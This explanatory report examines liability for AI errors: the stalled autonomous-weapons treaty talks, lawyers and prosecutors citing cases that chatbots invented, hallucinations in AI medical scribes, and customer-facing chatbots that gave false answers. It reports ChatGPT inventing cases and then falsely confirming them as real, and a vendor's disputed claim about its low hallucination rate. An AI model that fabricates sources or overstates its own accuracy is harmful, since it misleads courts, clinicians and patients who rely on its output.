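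The convention works by consensus, however, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, they adopted a weaker text. It asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The Guardian report attributes the outcome to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

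Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a model that only recommends targets to a person. States that want such a treaty would have to decide whether it should also regulate these recommendations.

### Whether a supplier should refuse

There are better arguments for the department's position than Hegseth's rhetoric about arrogance. An elected government answers for its wars and its officers can face a court-martial, while a company's executives answer to investors. The department is also better placed to measure errors in a particular use, because it and its contractors test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't run those tests. How reliable a system must be also depends on the alternative. A system that sometimes misidentifies an incoming missile may be worth using on a ship whose crew could not react in time.

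Michael also said in a declaration to the court that Anthropic had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But if Michael's account is right, even this arrangement could leave an officer waiting for a company's permission during an attack.

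Anthropic's case rests on a developer's knowledge of how its models fail across many uses, including failures that a military test might not reproduce. "All lawful uses" is also a weak safeguard when the directive sets no error rate and the law excuses reasonable mistakes. The civilians at risk took no part in the contract, and a developer that sells a model for a task it believes the model will get wrong has helped to cause the deaths that follow, even if the buyer made the final decision.

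A limit agreed before the sale seems easier to defend than a requirement to get the supplier's permission during an operation, because the state can still buy from someone else. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers. But this also means that one supplier's refusal protects civilians only if other capable suppliers refuse too, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many vendors that had never raised such concerns.

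Disclosure would still help when another company makes the sale, and American law already encourages it to some extent. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. How this defence applies to a general-purpose language model is unsettled. But disclosing a known error rate could let a developer sell the model and keep the defence, since a developer that hid it would struggle to show that it had met the duty to warn.

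## Lawyers and prosecutors who cited cases that do not exist

In October 2026 the High Court in England heard a challenge to the prosecution of a boy for rape. He was 11 at the time of the alleged offence, and his sister, the complainant, was seven. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had recorded the decision to continue the case. The record cited a 2024 precedent called *R v J* three times, but no such case exists.

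Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the key passages of the judgment. In a witness statement dated 15 October, the prosecutor told the court that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision in which the UK's highest court confirmed that Parliament had abolished a special defence for children under 14. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in her record did not appear in that case either, were wrong in law and contradicted CPS guidance.

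The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the false citation made no difference to the outcome. The boy's counsel accepted that the real question was whether the principles were wrong, and that several were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the claim. They announced no action against the prosecutor or the CPS.

They also made no finding that AI had produced *R v J*, and did not explain how it got into the record. Someone could shorten JTB to J by mistake, but that would not change the year from 2009 to 2024, so it is reasonable to suspect AI, though this is only a suspicion.

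The court's answer was fair on the law, since citing an invented case for a correct principle does not make the principle wrong. But the judges could say the principles were correct only because they had examined them themselves, and few decisions to prosecute get that kind of review.

### The CPS's earlier extradition case

The suspicion about *R v J* comes largely from a judgment in which the CPS did admit that AI was the likely source of its false citations. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), the CPS opposed appeals by two people whom Romania wanted extradited, and relied on *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, neither of which exists. The CPS told the court that the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not checked the document.

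A junior barrister repeated both citations in a second document nine days after the CPS's own document, and nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to let the appeals proceed. Months later the barrister could not find the cases and told the CPS. The next written argument, dated 2 February 2026, left the cases out without explanation. The appellants' lawyers, who had also failed to find them, raised the matter the next day. The CPS then wrongly told the court that its barristers had missed the error, and had to apologise a second time in June.

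The judge accepted the apologies because the errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the result, but warned that the errors might have had serious consequences in other circumstances. CPS managers had reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. They also reminded extradition lawyers of their duties and concluded that the problem was unlikely to recur.

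*R v J* may not prove them wrong. The boy's challenge was already under way by 15 July, the date of the High Court's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026), and the prosecutor may have written her record before the reminders went out. But the case arose in an ordinary prosecution, which suggests the CPS needed to look beyond one extradition lawyer's files.

### The rule that whoever signs must check

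Lawyers had a duty to check precedents long before chatbots existed, and looking one up usually takes only a minute or two. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The best-known application of that rule to AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. A passenger was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving trolley, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

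The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they had stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers questioned them. He fined the two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeals courts have since repeated to other lawyers.

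Asking ChatGPT again did not verify its first answer, because the second came from the same system. In June 2025, the English High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

In that case a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man who was suing a London council. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre instructing her dismissed the problem as cosmetic. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison, but chose not to,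 partly because she was so junior. It referred her to her regulator.

At the same time, the court dealt with an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI, and he too faced a referral to his regulator. The judges said professional guidance alone was not enough to stop lawyers citing nonexistent cases, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

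### How many cases, and who files them

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the main public count. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction from court documents.

Charlotin's database generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. Most recent entries list the AI tool as "implied", meaning that nobody identified it. The count leaves out every invented case that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in writing. It also covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to search.

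The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools. But some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases, because he has had less time to find those from the third quarter than those from the first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 in late December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases he had logged for 2026 by late November makes 2,102, so more than 200 others must have been added to the database late.

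Most of the people in the database represented themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and he cautions that it cannot show which group makes more errors. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms.

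Charlotin thinks that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and figures on AI use support him. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of civil lawsuits, other than debt collection cases, in two California counties. More than a third of those filed in 2026 showed signs of AI use. If that share is typical, only a small fraction of AI-assisted filings lead to a recorded case of invented citations, although nobody knows how many go unnoticed.

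### Sanctions in 2026

Courts respond unevenly, as 50 of the database's entries from the two weeks to 6 May 2026 show. In 28 of them the person had no lawyer. None of those 28 received a monetary penalty, and most got a warning. Lawyers were responsible in 18, and nine of these entries list a penalty, ranging from 1,000 to 17,200 dollars. The median was 2,500 dollars, half the fine in *Mata*. Some of the other cases were still open and might have ended in a penalty later.

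Courts have other sanctions that can hurt more than a fine, as these decisions from the same two weeks show:

| Decision | Who relied on invented material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Payne v. State*, Georgia | A prosecutor and a judge | Six-month ban from appearing before the state's supreme court, 12 hours of training; trial court's order cancelled |
| *Ibach v. Stewart*, Alabama | A lawyer | 17,200 dollars, a ban on filing and a referral to the bar |
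| *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon | A lawyer | Brief struck out; 8,044 dollars in costs |
| *Nisland v. Gericke*, Iowa | A person without a lawyer | Court treated the unsupported arguments as abandoned |
| *ARIH Québec c. Santé Québec*, Canada | An arbitrator | Award annulled |

In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

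Striking out a brief or removing a lawyer can also harm the client, who usually had no part in the research and may have to pay someone else to do the work again. Fining the lawyer avoids this. Courts cancel a ruling, by contrast, to protect the person it affects. In *Payne* the invented cases had already appeared in a judge's order, so it was too late for the other side to point them out before the ruling.

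Consultants who advise governments do not owe a court the duty that lawyers do. In 2025, under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars, Deloitte Australia gave the government a report on the system that automatically penalises welfare claimants who miss their obligations. A university researcher noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist, and it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded the final instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood, much as the High Court found that the prosecutor's legal principles did. The refund compensated the government, but the welfare claimants whom bad advice might have harmed were not party to the contract.

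### Research tools sold as reliable

Many lawyers hoped to avoid the problem by buying specialist research tools that search a database of real cases before they answer. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in 2024 with about 200 legal questions, some of them ordinary research questions and others containing a false premise. For example, they asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its source did not support it.

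The legal research tools hallucinated on 17% (Lexis+ AI) to 33% (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research) of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range. Searching real cases helped, but much less than the advertising implied. A link to a real case can make a false answer more convincing, because the reader sees that the case exists and may not open it.

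These rates are for products more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Hicks describes newer research by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which models wrote whole briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. That test measured different failures, so it does not show how far the earlier rates have fallen. But Charlotin's entries for April 2026 list LexisNexis products in two cases with invented precedents, and CoCounsel, another legal assistant, in a third.

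### Why sanctions have not stopped it

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter lawyers from repeating the mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. One reason is that a penalty deters people who know they are taking a risk, but a lawyer who believes a citation is real sees no risk. Automation bias makes that belief more likely.

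Fines alone are also probably too rare to make checking worth the money. Suppose it takes an hour, worth 300 dollars, to look up every case in a brief, and the usual fine for an invented one is 2,500 dollars. Checking would then save money only if more than 12% of unchecked briefs led to a fine (300 ÷ 2,500). The real share is probably far lower. Embarrassment and disciplinary proceedings hurt a lawyer much more than the fine, but people without a lawyer have no licence to lose, and many cannot afford the commercial databases that lawyers use.

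AI use has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Recorded cases could therefore rise even if each user became more careful, which makes their fall during 2026 a hopeful sign. However, better tools may explain the fall just as well as sanctions do.

### Disclosure, certificates and automatic checks

Some courts require people to disclose that they used AI. Judges then know which filings to examine more closely, but people may not admit using it, as with curl's form for bug reporters. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI even when the High Court asked. Disclosure will also become less useful as AI use becomes normal, because judges cannot give extra attention to half of all filings.

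Requiring filers to certify that they checked their citations avoids both problems. UNC Law Library reports that one US state amended its court rules in 2026 so that filers must verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether a chatbot or a person made the error. The objection is that lawyers already promise this when they sign a filing, and the lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* broke that promise. A certificate is probably more useful to people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case until the form requires them to check.

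Automatic checks do not depend on anyone's honesty. Free Law Project, the American charity that published Hicks's guide, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A court could run such a check when it receives a document and ask for a copy of any case that is flagged. It should not reject the document, since a genuine but obscure decision may be missing from the collection. The copy should come from a court or a legal publisher, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies that ChatGPT had written.

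Such a check establishes only that a case exists. Hicks notes that someone must still read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument. If the prosecutor had cited *R v JTB* from the start, the citation would have passed the check, and the boy's lawyers would still have disputed whether her principles came from it. A check made when documents reach the court would also have come too late for *R v J*, which was in the CPS's own record of its decision. Prosecutors need to run the check before they decide, because a mistake at that stage can affect whether someone faces trial.

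The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, consulted on new rules in 2026. It proposed that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in written arguments as long as a named professional takes responsibility for them. For witness statements at trial, lawyers would have to declare that AI had not generated or altered the evidence, and expert witnesses would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. The difference makes sense because what a witness saw can't be looked up the way a precedent can.

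The Council's proposals cover legal representatives, who account for a minority of the recorded cases. For everyone else, a free citation check built into the court's online filing form would probably prevent more errors than tougher penalties, since it would warn people before they misled anyone.

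## Medical records: invented text and a settlement over a claimed error rate

A false sentence in a medical note is harder to expose than a false legal precedent, which a lawyer can look up, because the only other account of the appointment is often the memory of the people in the room. Hospitals and clinics use two main kinds of AI system to write these records. An *AI scribe* transcribes a consultation and drafts a note or letter. Other systems summarise a patient's existing file. In both cases a clinician should check the draft.

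Patients sometimes find AI scribes' errors first. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes cases from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result. In another case, a scribe recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had never mentioned. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses 27 different AI scribes.

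### The rate that Pieces Technologies advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024, when at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

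Paxton's office alleged that Pieces broke the state's consumer protection law. In its press release on the settlement (Texas Attorney General, 2024), the office called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. The release gave no alternative error rate and did not explain how investigators tested the claim. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Pieces missed errors or defined "severe" so narrowly that few qualified.

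A year earlier, in a press release of August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) had put its severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. That figure is a hundred times higher than the one Texas challenged. The software may have improved that much. However, the release did not define "severe", so a hospital could not have checked either number.

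Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations and did not mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry had no common scale for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a reasonable complaint, but without a common scale, a hospital needs the vendor to explain its own.

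The agreement runs for five years, although Pieces said the attorney general could end it after one. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must disclose the meaning of any accuracy measure it advertises and how it calculated the result, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, what its known limitations are, and which misuses make errors more likely.

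Pieces paid no penalty, though Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Like the FTC's order against Evolv, the agreement sets no minimum accuracy.

### What an honest error rate needs

Suppose a scribe writes 100 notes of 50 statements each. A reviewer compares them with the recordings and finds 30 invented statements, spread over 25 notes. Two of the 30 could have caused serious harm. Another 20 notes contain no invention but leave out something important. All of these rates are correct:

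| What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Severe inventions, as a share of statements | 2 ÷ 5,000 = 0.04% |
| All inventions, as a share of statements | 30 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6% |
| Notes with at least one invention | 25 ÷ 100 = 25% |
| Notes with an invention or an important omission | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% |

The vendor could advertise an error rate of 0.04% and a critic could publish one of 45% without either of them lying. To compare the two, a hospital needs to know how each party defined an error (here, whether omissions count), what denominator it used and how it rated severity. Severity matters because a system with a low overall error rate can still make a dangerous mistake. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that also used video got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, but one of those errors was recording a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

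The test sample has to be large enough for the claim. If the true rate is one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. To be 95% confident that its rate is lower than that, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error in any of them. At five minutes each, the checking would take 25,000 hours. If the claim were about statements instead, 6,000 summaries of 50 statements might be enough, provided the errors were independent of one another. The sample should also resemble the hospital's own work, including patients with strong accents and relatives who interrupt.

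Finally, the measured error rate depends on what the reviewer is told to count as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to review notes by three commercial scribes under a strict standard and a lenient one. With the same model and evidence, the reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under the strict standard and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure.

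### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

In an early measurement of the problem, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text, which is the first step in a scribe's work. They used more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these fabrications, or about four transcripts in every thousand, to be harmful because they described violence, invented associations or implied false authority.

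*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses. People who struggle to find words are therefore more likely to get a false transcript. The same paper cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The 2024 rate is too old to describe current scribes. A transcript is also only an intermediate step, because the model that drafts the note can remove an invented phrase or add another.

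### Errors in notes that AI scribes write

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through the three scribes in the summer of 2026 and obtained 565 notes. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. Of the notes, 31.3% contained at least one of the 618. The failures were concentrated in allergies, medication and the patient's identity. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none could have taken place.

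The scribes had no access to a patient file, which in a real clinic might have supplied the name and date. If those invented details are excluded, the rate falls to 24.8%. The strict standard may also have left out real errors. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed findings, but thought all nine rejected findings in the sample were real errors too.

Scribes look much better when errors are counted per sentence. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The Asgari study had links to a vendor. Its rate doesn't necessarily conflict with the figure from Fox and colleagues. If each note has 30 sentences and errors fall at random,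 about 36% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰).

It is harder to find out how many errors clinicians catch. The best comparison is in a vendor's 2026 preprint, which Fox and colleagues summarise. It covered 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, and clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. If every automated finding was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the flawed notes. Some of those findings were probably too strict, so the clinicians may have missed a smaller share.

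Clinicians do much better when somebody points to the error. Fox and colleagues recruited an independent clinician, who saw 12 of the confirmed findings beside the full transcript and agreed with all 12. In ordinary practice a doctor sees only a fluent note. The doctor can still verify it against a fresh memory of the appointment, because that memory is independent of the AI system. This check works better for an invented examination, which should look unfamiliar, than for an omission, which leaves nothing on the page to notice. It also gets weaker if the doctor signs the note at the end of a long day.

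Many studies rely on clinicians to report errors in their own notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes, but a physician who overlooked an omission while signing would probably overlook it in the survey too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. This figure is a share of staff, so it can't be compared with the 18% of notes.

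Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. In a 2025 comparison by a vendor, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same appointments. In a larger comparison, thirty raters assessed notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen people without knowing who wrote which, and the human notes scored higher on every measure of quality. But Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, describes a trial in which two AI scribes improved some measures of burnout, although clinically significant inaccuracies still occurred. A less exhausted doctor may treat patients better, so a hospital could reasonably accept a few more errors in its notes if it had a dependable way of catching the dangerous ones.

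### When a scribe counts as a medical device

In the United States, a product that meets the legal definition of a medical device comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence of safety and effectiveness. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took several kinds of software out of that definition. It exempts administrative software, such as billing systems, and many electronic patient records. It also exempts *clinical decision support*, software that helps a professional decide on care, if the product meets four conditions:

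- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without dictating it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

*FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), from Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, explains that whether software counts as a medical device depends on the role of its output. Using generative AI does not by itself make it one. A scribe that only documents a conversation will therefore usually fall outside the device rules, while one that analyses a scan will not.

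The FDA relaxed its approach further on 6 January 2026. It now generally does not enforce device requirements for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this may cover a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report with a specific diagnosis, as long as a clinician reviews the result and the tool does not analyse the image.

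The fourth condition offers limited protection against hallucination. A doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation and still be misled if one of them is a heart attack the software invented. The exemption relies on the doctor to check the facts as well as the reasoning, which for a long hospital stay means opening the original file. Texas used consumer law to challenge accuracy claims about a hospital summariser.

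British regulators also classify products by what they are for. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set out its position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. Under that position, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests billing-style codes for conditions that someone named aloud, and leaves a clinician to review the result. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. A disclaimer does not exempt a product if its manufacturer promotes such a feature elsewhere.

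Marketing alone can determine whether a scribe counts as a medical device. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objects that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of how companies sell them. The rule is defensible because a doctor is more likely to rely on a product that promises better treatment. But a scribe that invents a diagnosis remains outside the device rules if its maker intended it only to summarise, even though the maker's intention doesn't make the patient any safer.

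Classifying a tool as a medical device would not guarantee that somebody catches its errors. Fortune (2025) reported that false diagnoses from an AI tool had entered an NHS patient's record, even though the tool was in a low-risk device category that required a clinician to review its output first. UK devices in class IIa and above must meet a more demanding test, certification by an outside body. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules, but the AI Act's additional duties for medical devices do not yet apply.

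### Who pays for a false note

Malpractice law is the law of negligence applied to professionals. A doctor who signs a note adopts it as their own, whoever drafted it, and owes the patient reasonable care in doing so. American courts usually ask what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, relying on expert witnesses. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the doctor's conduct, but they can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. A doctor who signed a note without reading it would therefore have a poor defence in arguing that everyone does the same.

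Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague prescribes penicillin a month later. The doctor's breach of duty is easy to show if they never read the note, and harder if they read it carefully and missed the omission. The colleague's reliance on the note does not normally break the chain of causation, because medical records are meant for other clinicians to rely on. But the colleague might share the blame for not asking the patient about allergies.

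The hospital will often pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that an NHS body may also owe the patient a duty that it cannot delegate. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. If it uses the time a scribe saves to book more appointments and leaves nobody time to check the notes, the fault lies mainly with its management. An NHS England letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for reviewing everything a scribe produces before anyone relies on it. It also expects boards to train staff, monitor risks and consider automation bias, so a board that has done none of this would find it hard to blame the doctor alone.

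The patient has a weaker claim against the vendor. The two usually have no contract, and American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under strict liability law. The vendor can also argue that it told doctors to check every draft. A hospital that has paid compensation may be able to recover some of it from the vendor, either under their contract or because the vendor was also at fault. NHS England advises organisations to set out each party's liability in the contract. A guarantee like the one Pieces offered could help a hospital in such a dispute, but only if the contract defines "severe hallucination".

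The disclosures that Texas required could move liability in either direction. A vendor that has described its product's failures can argue that the hospital knew the risk. But a vendor that advertised one severe error in 100,000 should bear a larger share of the liability, because its claim gave the hospital a reason to check less.

Many false notes cause no injury that a court would compensate. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who found an invented account of drug use in a medical letter. She might worry about what an insurer or her next doctor would think, but negligence law offers little compensation for that worry. Data protection law is more useful because British patients can ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected, and American patients can ask a provider to amend their records, but they have to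 discover the error first.

### Whether patients should be told and asked

NHS staff do not need a patient's opt-in consent to use an AI scribe for that patient's care, though official guidance asks them to mention the scribe at the start. American rules on recording vary by state, and California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll of 4,039 adults, 81% of whom wanted professionals to tell them if they were using an AI scribe and ask for consent. Another 11% did not want to be asked every time but wanted to be able to opt out. Only 23% would be comfortable with a scribe in a conversation about domestic abuse, compared with 48% for a routine check.

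Asking patients for consent adds only a sentence to the start of an appointment. Some will refuse a tool that lets the doctor look at them instead of a keyboard, but they lose little if the doctor can still type. The harder problem is that patients may agree only because refusing feels awkward in front of the doctor. Healthwatch England recommends telling people when they book, which gives them time to think about it.

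Consent to a recording does not make a false note any more acceptable. The patient in Gefen's article had agreed to the scribe, but the note still included the invented drug use. In Healthwatch England's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. Patients who know about the scribe and can read the note soon afterwards may catch some errors the doctor missed, since they were in the room too. But relying on patients to do this is unreliable when they are very ill, read little English or don't recognise the name of a drug, so the duty to check has to stay with the clinician.

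## Chatbots that misinform: whether the deployer or the developer pays

A clinician can correct an AI scribe's draft before anyone relies on it, but a chatbot on a company's website answers the public without anyone checking the answer first. A false answer may harm the customer who believes it or someone else it describes. Courts in Canada, Germany, the United States and China have ruled on whether the company that used the chatbot or the company that built it is responsible for such statements.

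### Companies that put a chatbot on their own website

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline's policy excluded claims after travel. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt sought 880 Canadian dollars at a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

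In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's false statement as a claim for *negligent misrepresentation*, which covers careless false statements. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that another page of the site had the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

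Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the false rule may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to both. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced the text, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear exclusion would have protected it.

A German court reached a similar result in May 2026 in a case about a cosmetic treatment clinic whose managing doctors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked about their qualifications, the clinic's chatbot falsely answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Two other answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist, and all three answers ended by offering an appointment. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the law on misleading commercial practices and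 published the judgment.

The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, which were correct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the clinic's conduct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this, largely because the clinic had fixed the problem so easily. After the association complained, the clinic had someone add an instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist, and the false answers stopped. The court took this as proof that the clinic controlled what the chatbot told customers. It ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the complaint.

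DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot like any other part of a website. The Hamm decision is less secure because the German court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice and the ruling was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

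Holding the deployer liable makes sense in both cases because the questions concerned the deployer's own business. Air Canada knew its fare rules and the clinic knew its doctors' qualifications, so each could easily have tested its chatbot on obvious questions. Neither decision settles whether the deployer can recover its loss from the developer.

### Why the defamation claim against OpenAI failed

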